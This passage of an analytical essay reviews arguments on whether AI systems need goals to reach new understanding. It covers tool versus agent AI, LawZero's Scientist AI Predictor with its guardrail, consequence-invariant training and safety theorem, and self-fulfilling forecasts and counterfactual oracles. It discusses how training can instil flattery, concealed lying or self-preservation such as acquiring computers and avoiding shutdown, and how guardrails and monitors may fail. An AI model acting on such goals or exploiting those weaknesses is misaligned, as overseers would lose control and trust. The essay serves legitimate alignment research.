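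Another commenter doubts that imitation and consequentialism are the only options, since people also learn a great deal from being surprised. Byrnes's design supports this. In *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning*, the world model learns entirely from its prediction errors, and he doesn't want RL in that component because it isn't supposed to decide anything. Much of the machine's knowledge would then be in a component that doesn't seek anything. But the rest of the machine would still choose what that component observes, since surprise can correct beliefs about what the machine is already observing but doesn't determine what it observes next.

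### Whether a goal is part of intelligence

Byrnes thinks minds gain new understanding by pursuing goals. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, defines intelligence itself in terms of goals. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he adopted the computer scientist John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. He said that predicting the next word doesn't count as a goal, because the prediction doesn't influence which word comes next.

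A definition of intelligence doesn't determine what a machine without goals could do. If such a machine explained how a cancer spreads, doctors could use the explanation even if Sutton declined to call the machine intelligent. But Sutton also makes claims that could turn out false, and Patel restates them in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*. One is that language models learn nothing during the long time people spend using them. Another is that in training they learn what a person would say next, not how the world responds to actions. A third is that a model trained on the texts of 1900 wouldn't come up with relativity.

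Patel thinks imitation and RL differ only in degree, whereas Sutton treats them as different in kind. He argues that imitation is RL with very short episodes. The model guesses the next *token* (a word or piece of a word), receives a reward that depends on how good the guess was, and the episode ends. Imitation also makes RL with longer episodes possible. Models have won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad after training on whether their answers were right, but nobody could have trained them to do so without starting from human text. Learning from human games first didn't prevent AlphaGo from becoming superhuman at Go. Its successor AlphaZero played even better without them, so they weren't necessary.

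If Patel is right about the continuum, knowing that a system was trained on rewards doesn't help much in judging whether it has goals, since even training to guess one word would qualify. The length of the episode matters more. When an episode is one token long and the text is fixed, training can't favour a guess for what it leads to. But when an episode runs to tens of thousands of tokens and ends in a single reward, training strengthens early thoughts because of what came after them. Training has to assign credit this way to produce the mathematician's taste in lemmas, and it can produce a taste for flattering the examiner in the same way if flattery raises the grade.

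### Tools and agents

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested that an AGI didn't have to be an agent. Either kind of program would calculate which action maximises some quantity, given the data. An agent would carry out that action, while a *tool* would show it to the user, along with its likely effects and some alternatives. His example of a tool was Google Maps, where a user who doesn't like the suggested route can change the settings. Karnofsky thought it was a category error to say that such a program wants anything, and he saw no reason to expect it to deceive its users.

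Yudkowsky argued in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* that seeing from a program's mathematics what it will do in the real world takes special skill. Someone with this skill can read the equations of AIXI, a theoretical design for an ideal agent, and see that it would try to gain control of its own reward channel. He thought people would need the same skill to build a planning oracle. He also wrote that an oracle that found better solutions to the Rubik's Cube than people have "needs to be capable of doing original computer science research".

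A reader called Eli asks whether this last claim is true, and suspects that the whole argument depends on it. The claim is false as a general rule, since chess programs find better moves than any person by running search code that people wrote. It is more plausible for problems that no known method solves, where the program has to discover a method as part of Karnofsky's first step. Byrnes's argument about choosing thoughts applies to that step, whether the program then acts on the result or only shows it to a user.

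The display also needs a rule for summarizing each plan, since it can't show the user all of the plan's countless effects. *Tools versus agents* argues that this rule takes the place of the utility function an agent would need. People can't find a good rule by comparing summaries, because they don't know the plans behind them. They can spot-check some summaries, which according to the post is better than letting an agent act freely but is still a weak safeguard.

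Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI and statistics, accepts that people could build tool AIs but argues that they won't stick with them. According to *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, agents sell better because users want things done and because people are slow. If a human supervisor takes up half the time a trading program needs for each decision, improving the program can at most double its speed. In chess played by teams of people and computers, the people at first chose most of the moves. From about 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided who won.

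Gwern also argues that agents learn better because they can choose their data and computations. Suppose a chemist wants to find the lowest effective dose among 1,024, and knows that the highest one works. She needs 1,023 tests if she has to choose them all in advance, but only ten if she can choose each dose after seeing the previous result, because each test then halves the range. Gwern gives many similar examples, from clinical trials that stop early to neural networks that concentrate on the relevant parts of an image. He adds a short proof that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool. An agent can match the tool by not acting when actions don't help, and can do better when they do. This assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when actions help.

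Gwern concedes that the proof allows a tie. He also uses "action" very broadly. Many of the actions on his list take place inside the computer, such as choosing where to direct attention, how long to compute and which examples to learn from. A system whose only output is an answer can make all of these choices. Even the tenfold halving needs just a few lines of code, with no goal concerning the drug. Gwern makes a good case that systems which choose what to compute will beat systems which don't. His case that they must also act on the world is weaker, except where they can get the facts they need only by acting on it.

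### Wanting an answer and wanting the world changed

A mathematician can want to know whether a conjecture is true without wanting it to be true. A disproof would satisfy her as well as a proof, because she wants to change what she knows. So even if a system has to try in order to reach new understanding, it doesn't follow that it is trying to bring about a particular state of the world. Those who expect such a system to be dangerous think the desire to find out would lead it to do so anyway.

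One possible danger comes from a search's need for computers and time. The search for the four lemmas takes about 104 hours on average, or roughly ten with ten times as many computers. If somebody switches it off after 50 hours, there is only a 38% chance that it has found the proof. Acquiring computers and staying switched on would be instrumental goals for a system that understood this and could act on it. Gwern relays Bostrom's related worry that an oracle could make questions about the world easier to answer by simplifying or controlling the world.

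The other route goes through training, which may not instil the goal the trainers intended. Byrnes worries that a system given curiosity as one of its rewards, to make it learn well, might come to love inventing and solving ever harder mathematical problems, and use up everything within reach to do so. As far as he can tell, the human value function also doesn't clearly separate means from ends, so a system that first valued a smaller laser for the microscope's sake could come to want the laser for its own sake. And a system penalised for lying may learn to avoid getting caught lying. *The fraught voyage of aligned novelty* makes a broader claim, that agency emerges without warning in any mind that goes far enough into new territory, and that such a mind will probably have large effects on the world. But a theory can also have large effects because people use it, which requires no agency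 in whatever produced it.

A search for lemmas, however, chooses only among formulas, so actions such as buying a computer are not among its options. If the system needs an experiment, it can propose the one expected to be most informative and let people decide whether to run it. Training can also remove the benefit of interfering. Byrnes pointed out in 2019 that if people fix the data in advance, a system gains nothing in training from looking for files that are easier to predict, although he later became less confident of that part of his case. Designs such as the Explainer from LawZero, Yoshua Bengio's research organisation, rely on a similar idea. Byrnes is also happy for systems that search ruthlessly to play chess and design chips.

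He worries about open-ended learning without people, and his box assumes this, because nobody outside may tell the models which of their ideas were wrong. If researchers opened the box every evening, ran the experiments and reported the failures, they would supply much of the ground truth, and the models could confine themselves to proposing explanations. The models might still understand biology better than any biologist, but they couldn't replace the whole civilisation of researchers, which is much harder than understanding a subject. But Gwern's point about the slow supervisor also applies, since a laboratory that opens the box every evening will find it hard to keep up with one that leaves it shut.

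## The case that a system can understand without having goals

We can use Newton's law of gravitation to predict where an apple will land, but the law doesn't favour any landing place. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award, thinks engineers can build an AI that likewise predicts without preferring any outcome. At LawZero, the non-profit he launched in Montreal in 2025, he and his colleagues are working on such a system, called Scientist AI, which should predict anything from the motion of particles to the behaviour of people and other AIs. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) cites the laws of nature as evidence that prediction without preference is possible in principle.

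The laws of physics show that a description of the world can be accurate without containing preferences. But the people who discovered those laws badly wanted to know, and Byrnes's argument is about the process of reaching new understanding. LawZero therefore needs a training process that produces a good description without giving the system goals.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues made the first full proposal, without equations, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Their design combined a world model that generates theories to explain data with an inference machine that uses those theories to answer questions. They wanted it to help human scientists, to check what AI agents propose to do, and eventually to help build superintelligent AI more safely. Fornasiere and colleagues published a non-technical overview in March 2026. That July, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested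 AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gave a formal argument for the safety of the component that makes the predictions.

The March overview describes agency as resting on three pillars, each a matter of degree. *Affordances* are the actions open to a system. A set of scales can only display a weight, while a language model with internet access can send emails and run code. *Goal-directedness* means preferring one outcome to another, all else being equal. A chess engine prefers winning, and even a program that sorts pictures has a preference if its designers artificially give one category double weight. *Intelligence* is the ability to learn, remember and draw inferences. Fornasiere and colleagues argue that removing any one pillar greatly reduces the risk. They want to keep the intelligence, avoid goal-directedness and restrict the affordances. They can't remove all affordances,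 because a system must give answers to be useful, and those answers can change what readers do.

### Recording who said what

A language model trained on an internet full of pages declaring the Earth flat would tend to write that the Earth is flat. LawZero wants to rewrite the training data so that each page becomes a true statement about its author, a process it calls *contextualisation*. Ptolemy's false claim that the Sun goes round the Earth, for example, would become the true statement that Ptolemy wrote this. LawZero records something as plain fact only if it is a direct measurement, the output of a program that someone has run, or a proven result. Everything else becomes a *communication act*, with a note of who made it, where and when. Even "Hello!" can be included, as the fact that somebody said it. The truth of a reported claim is then a *latent variable*, which the system has to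 infer because it isn't in the data.

Suppose a claim starts with a 10% chance of being true, and a journal would print it with 90% probability if it were true and 20% if it were false. One article raises the chance that the claim is true to 33%. If a second, equally reliable journal checks the claim independently and prints it too, the chance rises to 69%. But if the second journal copied the first, the chance stays at 33%, however many other copies appear. A system that reasons this way would learn very little about the Earth from reading many flat-Earth pages, though it would learn a lot about the people who write them.

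The *Predictor* makes these inferences. It takes a statement and a context and returns its estimate of the probability that the statement is true. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, for which the output is 0.05. Ideally the output would equal the *Bayesian posterior*, the probability that follows from a set of starting beliefs (the *prior*) and the data. The prior covers causal models of the world, written as programs, and gives more weight to shorter ones. An answer can be wrong and still be honest as Bengio and colleagues define it, which requires that the answer depend only on the prior, the kinds of model allowed and the data, and not on the effects of giving it.

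Training adjusts the Predictor to reduce a score J, which is zero only if every answer matches the posterior. In the 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues concluded that such a system should become safer and more accurate with more computing power, because there is only one best solution. But nobody can compute the posterior exactly for a model of the whole world, so any real Predictor will only approximate it.

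Outside mathematics and the formal sciences, nearly all the records are communication acts, so it is unclear how the Predictor would interpret a statement in the plain factual form. Bengio and colleagues therefore require that whenever a record reports someone claiming X, the system must consider "X is true" as a possible explanation. They expect the system to favor facts as explanations. If a compound has some property, that one fact accounts for what many laboratories wrote about it in several languages, while "people say so" has to account for each report separately. They treat this as an assumption and suggest testing it, for example by checking that answers stay the same under paraphrase and translation.

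The assumption is most plausible where measurements can expose a false claim. If every textbook makes the same false claim and no measurement in the data contradicts it, the claim's truth and a shared belief in it would explain the textbooks equally well. A system that understood the subject better than experts do would have to tell these two explanations apart.

Bengio and colleagues specify what contextualisation has to achieve but don't provide an algorithm. An automated process would have to sort a vast number of documents, and whenever it put a false claim in the factual form, it would train the Predictor to treat that claim as observed.

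Contextualisation also doesn't remove the ability to imitate. A user could give the Predictor the opening of any text and ask how likely the author was to continue with each possible next word, which turns the Predictor back into a language model. Bengio and colleagues mention this to show that their system needn't be less capable than existing ones. But a short program could use the same method to write as any author would, including one with dangerous goals. Fornasiere and colleagues would limit public users to the factual form and forbid questions about what agents would do, such as how an expert chemist would make LSD. Another copy of the system would do the filtering.

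### Explanations and the guardrail

The Predictor can answer at once or with help from the *Explainer*, a second trained component that proposes hypotheses relevant to the question. Suppose someone asks whether a drug will work, and the Explainer proposes "the drug reaches the brain". The Predictor gives this a probability of 60%. It also estimates that the drug has a 50% chance of working if it reaches the brain and a 5% chance if it doesn't. The answer is then 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 32%. In practice the Explainer would propose several sets of hypotheses, the system would average the results, and the user could read the hypotheses as an explanation. For a mathematical conjecture, the hypothesis can be a sketch of a proof.

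Fornasiere and colleagues call the two components the generator and the estimator, and they think only the estimator has to be neutral. The generator can sometimes produce misleading or self-serving arguments, as long as the estimator judges them impartially. They compare this to proof systems in computer science, where a weak but trustworthy verifier can make good use of a powerful but untrusted prover.

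The comparison with formal proof is somewhat generous. If the Predictor's probabilities were exact, the Explainer's choice of hypotheses wouldn't matter, because averaging over the cases where a hypothesis is true and where it is false would always give the same total. But a real Predictor might give 20% when asked directly about the drug and 32% when asked through a hypothesis about the brain, so the Explainer can shift the answer by choosing different hypotheses. Training penalises these inconsistencies but can't check every combination, whereas a proof checker can verify every step of a formal proof.

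A scaffold controls which answers reach the user. Before releasing one, it runs a check that LawZero calls the *guardrail*, in which the Predictor estimates how likely some specified harm is if the user sees the answer and how likely it is if the user sees nothing. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether a certain procedure will produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor puts the chance at 55%. It also estimates a 30% chance of harm if the user learns this, so the scaffold withholds the figure and returns a symbol meaning "no prediction". If the chance of harm without the answer were 1%, releasing it would raise the odds of harm about 42-fold, from 1:99 to 3:7.

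The guardrail limits how much each answer may raise the logarithm of the odds, but small increases can add up. If each answer may raise it by 0.01, or the odds by about 1%, 500 answers could multiply the odds by as much as e⁵, or about 148. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this and leave it to the designers of an actual system to show that the limits on single answers keep the total risk acceptable. They also assume that saying nothing is the cautious choice, which may not be true in an emergency.

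### Training that ignores consequences

A footballer who wants to be right about a match can predict that his own side will lose and then play badly. LawZero uses this example to explain why rewarding accuracy alone is unsafe if the predictor can influence what it predicts. Its remedy is *consequence-invariant training*, in which the effects of the system's deployed answers never influence which system training selects. The score, the rule for adjusting the network, and the choice among saved versions must not reward a Predictor for what its answers cause or for what anyone expects them to cause.

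This rules out most of the RL that companies use on language models, because training on human approval rewards an answer for its effect on the rater, and training an agent in an environment rewards it for what its actions lead to. LawZero may not even compare saved versions of the Predictor by how accurate their forecasts proved after release, since a version could score well by making its forecasts come true. Fornasiere and colleagues also exclude scores that depend on anticipated future performance, as in planning with a world model. Nobody may reward the Predictor even for preventing harm, because that too would train it to choose answers for their effects. Only the guardrail and the rest of the scaffold may weigh consequences.

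The Predictor can still learn about consequences. Trainers may ask it what would happen if it gave a certain answer and score the reply for accuracy, although Fornasiere and colleagues say that ensuring accurate answers to such counterfactual questions is an open problem. If people later observe an answer's effects, they may add them to the data for a new training run. Selection by consequences would return to some extent if people kept designs that did well in use and dropped those that did badly. But choosing the best of 16 designs supplies only four bits of information, far less than a complicated plan would require.

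The rule also seems to allow some training on rewards. Bengio and colleagues say that a component that learns which tools to call should be judged by whether J improves. A program could presumably learn in the same way which lemmas help the Predictor match a fixed set of records. It could then acquire something like a mathematician's taste, which Byrnes thinks new understanding requires, without being rewarded for pleasing an examiner.

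Bengio and colleagues also define the property mathematically. Suppose a counter on a number line moves one step left or right each turn. Whatever probability the Predictor announces for a step right becomes the true probability, as long as it is between 25% and 75%. A Predictor could steer the counter to +5 by announcing a high probability when the counter is below 5 and a low one when it is above. But apart from the Predictor's announcements, nothing distinguishes left from right, so a consequence-invariant Predictor must give the same answers if we swap the two. It therefore can't favour either direction when the counter is at zero, whereas a Predictor steering towards +5 would have to favour right there.

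Bengio and colleagues require training to treat a Predictor and its mirror image alike, though they don't expect every half-trained Predictor to be symmetrical. They point out that a Predictor could still steer the counter towards zero, because zero is its own mirror image. The protection the definition gives depends on how many such symmetries the world has. They don't analyse this, but few real outcomes have such an exact counterpart.

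### Counting the dangerous Predictors

Training starts with a randomly initialized network, which is too incoherent to pursue a plan, and is meant to end at the posterior, which has no plan. Fornasiere and colleagues conclude that the difficulty is in between, because training might pass through or stop at a Predictor that has picked up a goal. The theorem in the July paper is about this intermediate part of training.

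It starts from some harm chosen by the designers, such as the system copying itself to an outside server. A Predictor is dangerous if using it behind its own guardrail raises the log-odds of that harm by more than a chosen limit, compared with a system that never answers. The honest posterior is the judge of how much the log-odds rise. Bengio and colleagues then sort all possible Predictors into *loss bands*, groups with about the same score J. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training. C_bad is the largest factor by which training multiplies that share in any band. At every step of training,

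probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

If at most one Predictor in a million is dangerous in each band, and training makes dangerous ones at most a thousand times more common (a factor called C_bad), then the chance of ending up with a dangerous one is at most one in a thousand. The product of these two numbers limits the share of dangerous Predictors in each band, so it also limits the average over all bands. Bengio and colleagues say the result is just algebra once one grants that C_bad exists. If C_bad were a million in this example, the bound would be 1, which is useless. The result's value therefore depends on the size of two numbers that nobody can compute directly.

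Bengio and colleagues expect R_shell to be tiny because serious harm takes many coordinated errors. Their example is a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. For the chatbot to gradually drive 100 healthy users into severe illness, the guardrail might have to misjudge 100 replies to each user. If each misjudgement had a 1% chance and was independent of the others, the chance of all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They call the 1% illustrative, and the theorem doesn't assume independence.

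An appendix gives an idealised calculation with less extreme results. Picture a Predictor's errors as an arrow in a space with d dimensions, roughly one for each question it can answer. The loss band fixes the length of the arrow, and its direction is random. Harm requires that at least a share v of the arrow's squared length lie in m particular dimensions, where the average share is only m/d. The probability of this is at most

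exp( −(d/2) × [ v ln(v/(m/d)) + (1 − v) ln((1 − v)/(1 − m/d)) ] ).

With d = 1,000, m = 10 and v = 0.1, a dangerous Predictor has ten times the average share of its error in the ten dimensions that matter. The bracket is 0.2303 − 0.0858 = 0.1445. Multiplying by 500 gives 72.2, so the bound is about e⁻⁷², or 4 × 10⁻³².

Training adds a term to this exponent. The term measures how well the features that training responds to, such as the slope and curvature of the score, happen to distinguish dangerous Predictors from others. If it equals 70, the exponent rises to −2.2 and the bound to about 0.11. Bengio and colleagues expect the term to grow with m, the number of dimensions that matter for the harm, and not with the much larger d. But they haven't tested this, and with m = 10 a term of 70 is only 7 per dimension. The exponent has two further terms, one for an uneven starting distribution and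 one for the number of different patterns of error that could cause the harm.

A term of 70 means that training makes dangerous Predictors e⁷⁰, or 2.5 × 10³⁰, times more common within their band. A single mistake that causes many errors can have nearly this large an effect. Suppose a Predictor makes 100 errors about harm, each equally likely to be too high or too low. If the errors are independent, they are all too low about once in 10³⁰ cases. If they all stem from one wrong belief, such as a belief about how harmful a family of chemicals is, they are all too low half the time, which is about e⁶⁹ times as often. Training tends to produce such shared mistakes because it favours general rules over a separate answer to each question. The 10,000 misjudged replies could likewise follow from one wrong belief about flattery.

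Bengio and colleagues accept that a systematic misreading of this kind would be dangerous. They expect it to be rare because it would contradict other things the Predictor has learned, and training penalises contradictions. That seems right for crude mistakes, but it is less reassuring about a wrong belief that fits most of the data, because the errors it causes are consistent with each other.

The training term can matter even when the number of possible questions is very large. With d at one million and v still at 0.1, the exponent is about −413,000, and a training term of 70 makes no difference. But harm may depend on how large the errors on ten crucial questions are, rather than on whether they make up a tenth of all the errors. If v stays at ten times the average share as d grows, the exponent settles at about −70, however many questions there are. To help with this, Bengio and colleagues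 require training to give questions about harm a minimum weight, so that errors on them affect the score.

Researchers could refute a small R_shell by drawing many Predictors from the same loss band, attacking them and finding that a good share are dangerous. They could hardly confirm it that way, because a million independent samples without a dangerous one would show, with 95% confidence, only that the rate is below about three in a million. Anyone who doubts the assumption about C_bad can fall back on the weaker result that a Predictor with enough computing power approaches the posterior and becomes as safe as the posterior would be behind its guardrail. That result doesn't establish whether a Predictor is safe when training actually stops.

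In its announcement *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), LawZero concludes that there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety, since the same honesty that makes the Predictor useful would make coordinated deception unlikely. This conclusion applies at most to the Predictor itself, because with a guardrail in place, a stricter limit on harm means that users get fewer answers.

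The argument covers only goals that arise within a single Predictor, and it assumes that nobody rigged the data or the prior. It doesn't cover people who misuse honest answers, mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, agents that engineers build on top of the Predictor, or interactions between several Predictors. Bengio and colleagues also concede that an inner optimiser might hold beliefs that it never expresses through the Explainer. They reply that it could do serious harm only through a coordinated pattern of errors, which the theorem already bounds. But an inner optimiser is the kind of thing that would coordinate errors, so this reply again relies on training not making such Predictors much more common.

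### Who does the searching

In an appendix to the July paper, Bengio and colleagues respond to the objection that a competitive AI has to be active, since it must run experiments, look things up and adapt to what it finds. They argue that the component that acts can be separate from the one that has to stay honest. A scaffold or a person can search databases, run simulations and call other programs, while the Predictor only receives the results. They allow tools if these reduce the error on the current question and don't train the Predictor to steer the world through its calls.

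Choosing experiments can work the same way. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues claimed that scientists can derive good experiments from probabilities without any RL agent. Suppose theories A and B are equally likely. An experiment with an even chance of a positive result under both theories can't distinguish them. If a positive result has a 90% chance under A and a 10% chance under B, then either result leaves one theory with a probability of 90%, which removes about half of the uncertainty (0.53 of one bit). A few lines of code could rank a thousand experiments this way. The Predictor would average over A and B without having a goal of finding out which is true.

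The design therefore still relies on search, but moves some of it into training. When the Explainer and the Predictor work together, they come close to searching for explanations, although they average over hypotheses instead of keeping the best one. The Explainer's skill at proposing hypotheses is amortised search, since it learned in training which ones help to account for the records. This concedes part of what Byrnes says about new understanding, because the system does have to look for good ideas. In training, however, those ideas are scored only by how well they explain data that are already fixed.

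Using the Predictor to find a cure would still require a search for outcomes. A program could generate a million molecules, use the Predictor to estimate how likely each is to shrink a tumour, and keep the best. Yudkowsky's point that a plan can itself be dangerous applies to this program as much as to any other planner. Its advantages are that people can read and change its selection criterion, and that it stops at the end of its list. But an engineer could also use the Predictor to guide a program that never stops, and Bengio and colleagues say the whole system may be an agent even if the Predictor isn't.

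Such a search also means that errors can be dangerous without being coordinated. If the Predictor scores one useless molecule in 10,000 far too high, a million candidates will include about 100 of them, and they may crowd the top of the list. The same applies to plans that the guardrail wrongly classifies as harmless. The scaffold finds these errors even if the Predictor doesn't aim for them. A scaffold that tries many candidates has to allow for this, and the July theorem doesn't show how. It treats the Predictor as a source of answers and doesn't cover agents.

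### Criticism and progress so far

*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a forum post about the 2025 proposal, objects that the system couldn't learn what causes what. If people who take a drug recover more often, the drug may have cured them, or healthier people may have been more likely to take it. The critic writes that nobody can tell which without acting or making causal assumptions, however much data they have. The critic adds that Bengio's team would weaken its system by not letting it explore, and would always lag behind laboratories that let theirs. A commenter replies that useful causal assumptions are easy to come by, because causes generally precede effects and people are usually right when they say that one thing caused another. The critic answers that a system relying on such assumptions would only index what people already know.

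Both of them overlook that a system can learn from other people's actions. When doctors assign a drug at random, nobody has reason to suspect that healthier people chose it, and anyone who reads the results can draw the same conclusion as the doctors. LawZero wants medical studies and replicated measurements in its data. The critic's objection still holds when nobody has run the right experiment. The Predictor then has to wait for somebody to run it, so Gwern's point about slow supervisors applies.

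The critic's other main worry is that the answer to a question such as "How can cancer be cured?" might include building an AI agent to do it. The Predictor as described in July doesn't write plans, but the Explainer or a scaffold might, and the guardrail would then have to detect the danger of releasing the plan. The critic also doubts that anyone can train such a system without human text, and expects that training on it would again produce a model that can play a malicious character. LawZero's answer to that is contextualisation, but nobody has yet shown that it works.

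The critic praises the three pillars as a way to describe risky systems, but adds that enough intelligence can trivially lead to the other two. LawZero argues that it won't if training never rewards outcomes. The example of physics can't settle this, because the laws of physics don't come from training.

Experiments could help, but LawZero doesn't appear to have published results from a trained Predictor by the end of 2026. It lists a study of whether language models can recognise certain kinds of noise in their own workings, which might let a model detect that it is in training. That is relevant to safety but doesn't test the design. At LawZero's launch, Bengio said the aim was to demonstrate the method and then persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for training at the scale of the leading models (TRT World, *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive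 humans*). He also said that a guardrail has to be at least as smart as the agent it monitors.

In September 2026, Canada and Germany committed some of that money, 300 million Canadian dollars, partly for computing infrastructure, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, published that November, still describes the system as one researchers are building.

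LawZero's first product may also differ from the system in the formal argument. The Logic's *the small team in montreal trying to save the world from ai* reports that the immediate goal is a guardrail for existing models, and that an entirely new model would perhaps come at the end. The July argument requires a Predictor that starts from random settings and learns only from contextualised data. If LawZero builds its first guardrails by adapting an existing language model, the guardrails will start with whatever that model learned from ordinary human text. Bengio and colleagues think experiments with such hybrids could still provide evidence about the method, but the theorem wouldn't apply to the hybrids.

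## The case that the danger does not lie in search itself

A system could cause a disaster just by answering questions, even if it has no goals, and one that searches hard could be harmless if its search is narrow enough. To the extent that both are possible, an overseer can't judge how dangerous a system is by whether it searches. That complicates the view of Yudkowsky and Soares, who think the danger of advanced AI lies in the search for plans that work, and LawZero's aim of building a Predictor that never searches for outcomes.

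### Forecasts that come true because people believe them

In 1948 the sociologist Robert Merton coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" for a false belief that leads people to act in ways that make it true. According to *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009), a handbook chapter, he illustrated the idea with an imaginary bank run.

Suppose a bank has a 10% chance of failing this year if the announced risk is below 30%. If the announced risk is 30% or more, depositors rush to withdraw their money and the chance of failure rises to 99%. A forecaster who announces 10% is then right, and so is one who announces 99%. But they don't get the same score. Under the logarithmic rule, counted here as a loss so that lower is better, the expected scores are

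- announcing 10%: −0.1 ln 0.1 − 0.9 ln 0.9 ≈ 0.33
- announcing 99%: −0.99 ln 0.99 − 0.01 ln 0.01 ≈ 0.06.

The higher forecast does better because a nearly certain event is easier to predict. If engineers try two versions of a forecasting program on 100 such banks each and keep the version with the lower loss, they will probably keep the one that led to about 99 failures instead of 10.

Neither version has to search or have a goal, since each could be a line of code that prints a number. The engineers selected programs by scoring them on outcomes that the programs had influenced. LawZero's consequence-invariant training rules out this kind of scoring.

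A run can also start without anyone selecting for a low loss. Suppose that each year the engineers set the forecast to the previous year's failure rate, ignoring the effect of the announcement. If they start at 25%, the failure rate is 10%, and the forecast settles there. If they start at 35%, the failure rate is 99%, so the next forecast is 99%, and every later year seems to confirm it. Perdomo and colleagues, who named *performative prediction* in 2020, call a forecast *performatively stable* if it is still right after people have reacted to it, as both 10% and 99% are here.

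Abram Demski's *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* imagines a prediction machine whose makers come to worry that it could manipulate the world to make its predictions come true. It might matter whether the machine's world model identifies the predictions as its own. *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)* (John_Maxwell, 2019) considers a machine whose world model includes the Predict-O-Matic but doesn't identify it as the machine itself. This might rule out deliberate manipulation, but the program that printed 99% had no model of itself either.

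Choosing a better scoring rule doesn't solve the problem. A *strictly proper* rule gives the honest probability the best expected score, provided announcing it doesn't affect the outcome. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) considers a world in which every announced probability comes true, and notes that even under such a rule some of these self-fulfilling answers score strictly better than others. An inaccurate answer can also score better than the only accurate one. Suppose announcing a probability p makes an event happen with probability 0.85p + 0.075. Then 50% is the only accurate announcement, and its expected logarithmic loss is 0.69. Announcing 98% is inaccurate, because it makes the event 91% likely, but its expected loss is 0.38.

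### Ways to keep a forecaster honest

Stuart Armstrong's *counterfactual oracle* removes the reward for causing a bank run. A random device occasionally erases the oracle's answer before anyone reads it, and only erased answers count towards its score. Nobody reacts to an erased answer, so the oracle does best by reporting how likely the bank is to fail if no forecast appears. Answers that people read produce no training data, so if the device erases one answer in 100, engineers have to ask about 100,000 questions to get 1,000 scored answers.

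Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that the oracle describes a situation that no longer exists once someone has read its answer. Suppose a bank would have a 35% chance of failing if no forecast appeared. The oracle accurately reports 35%, but depositors read the report and rush to withdraw their money, which raises the risk to 99%. The report caused the run even though the oracle's training didn't reward causing one.

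Bengio and colleagues require LawZero's Predictor to treat its own published answer as an *intervention*, as if someone had set the number from outside. Depositors who hear a well-informed forecaster announce a 99% risk may infer that the bank was already in trouble, but they could infer nothing about its past if they knew a technician had typed in the number at random. The Predictor has to treat its answer like the technician's number and calculate only what publishing it would cause. It can then report that the risk is 10% after any announcement below 30%, and 99% after any other.

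The scaffold looks for a number that the Predictor would still give after accounting for the effects of publishing it. In this example it finds 10% and 99%, and chooses between them by criteria that people wrote in advance, such as which is safer. The choice still affects the bank, but it happens in code that people can inspect.

Sometimes no number passes this test. Suppose the government rescues any bank whose announced risk of failure is at least 30%, so that banks fail 5% of the time if rescued and 50% of the time if not. Announcing 50% lowers the risk to 5%, while announcing 5% leaves it at 50%. Bengio and colleagues say the scaffold can then release the prediction that comes closest to being consistent. In whole percentages that is 29%, which is 21 points too low, whereas 30% would be 25 points too high. But announcing 29% leaves the bank with a 50% chance of failing, when announcing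 30% would have cut it to 5%. Anyone who programs the scaffold to prefer the more accurate number is therefore making a choice that affects whether the bank is rescued.

Regulators could also ask for the risk under each action they might take, such as guaranteeing deposits or doing nothing, and decide for themselves. This makes the decision explicit, but a forecaster that gains from easily predicted outcomes could still distort its estimates to influence the regulators' choice.

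Heitzig wants to take the choice away from the oracle altogether by having it report a set of probabilities. The set must contain exactly those probabilities that could come about if people acted on the whole set or on any part of it. In symbols, he asks for the smallest set C such that

C = { f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C },

where f(C′) is the probability of the event if the oracle announces C′, and announcing the empty set counts as giving no answer. A theorem by Knaster and Tarski guarantees that there is a smallest such set.

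Suppose the bank's depositors react to the highest number in the oracle's answer. If the bank's risk is 10% when nothing is announced, the oracle answers {10%}, because announcing 10% doesn't change the risk. If the risk is 35% when nothing is announced, the oracle starts with {35%}. Announcing that number would raise the risk to 99%, so the oracle has to add 99%. The resulting answer, {35%, 99%}, is self-consistent, but publishing it causes a run. Heitzig accepts such effects, since people consult an oracle to act on its answers, and aims only to remove the oracle's discretion.

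The designers also keep some discretion. Heitzig offers a variant that includes every number that would come true if announced by itself. For the 10% bank this gives {10%, 99%}, which causes the run that the smaller set avoids. In his example, a start-up has a 40% chance of success if the oracle doesn't answer, and a forecast of 10%, 80% or 90% would come true if announced. The smallest set includes 10% but not 80% or 90%, so the founder doesn't learn that a confident forecast could have helped her. The variant gives the range from 10% to 90%. Heitzig leaves open which set is better.

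The bank examples show that a system can do serious harm without searching, but this harm is easier to stop than the kind Yudkowsky has in mind. If the government guaranteed all deposits, the line of code that prints 99% would stop causing runs and wouldn't look for another way to ruin the bank. A predictor that searched for the highest-scoring answer might find another way.

### Predicting someone dangerous

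A predictor can also be dangerous because it accurately predicts what someone dangerous would do. The pseudonymous writer janus argued in *Simulators* (2022) that a language model trained on prediction is best seen as a simulator, which can produce characters with many different goals without having those goals itself. In *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues largely agree that people can steer a predictor towards different targets in this way.

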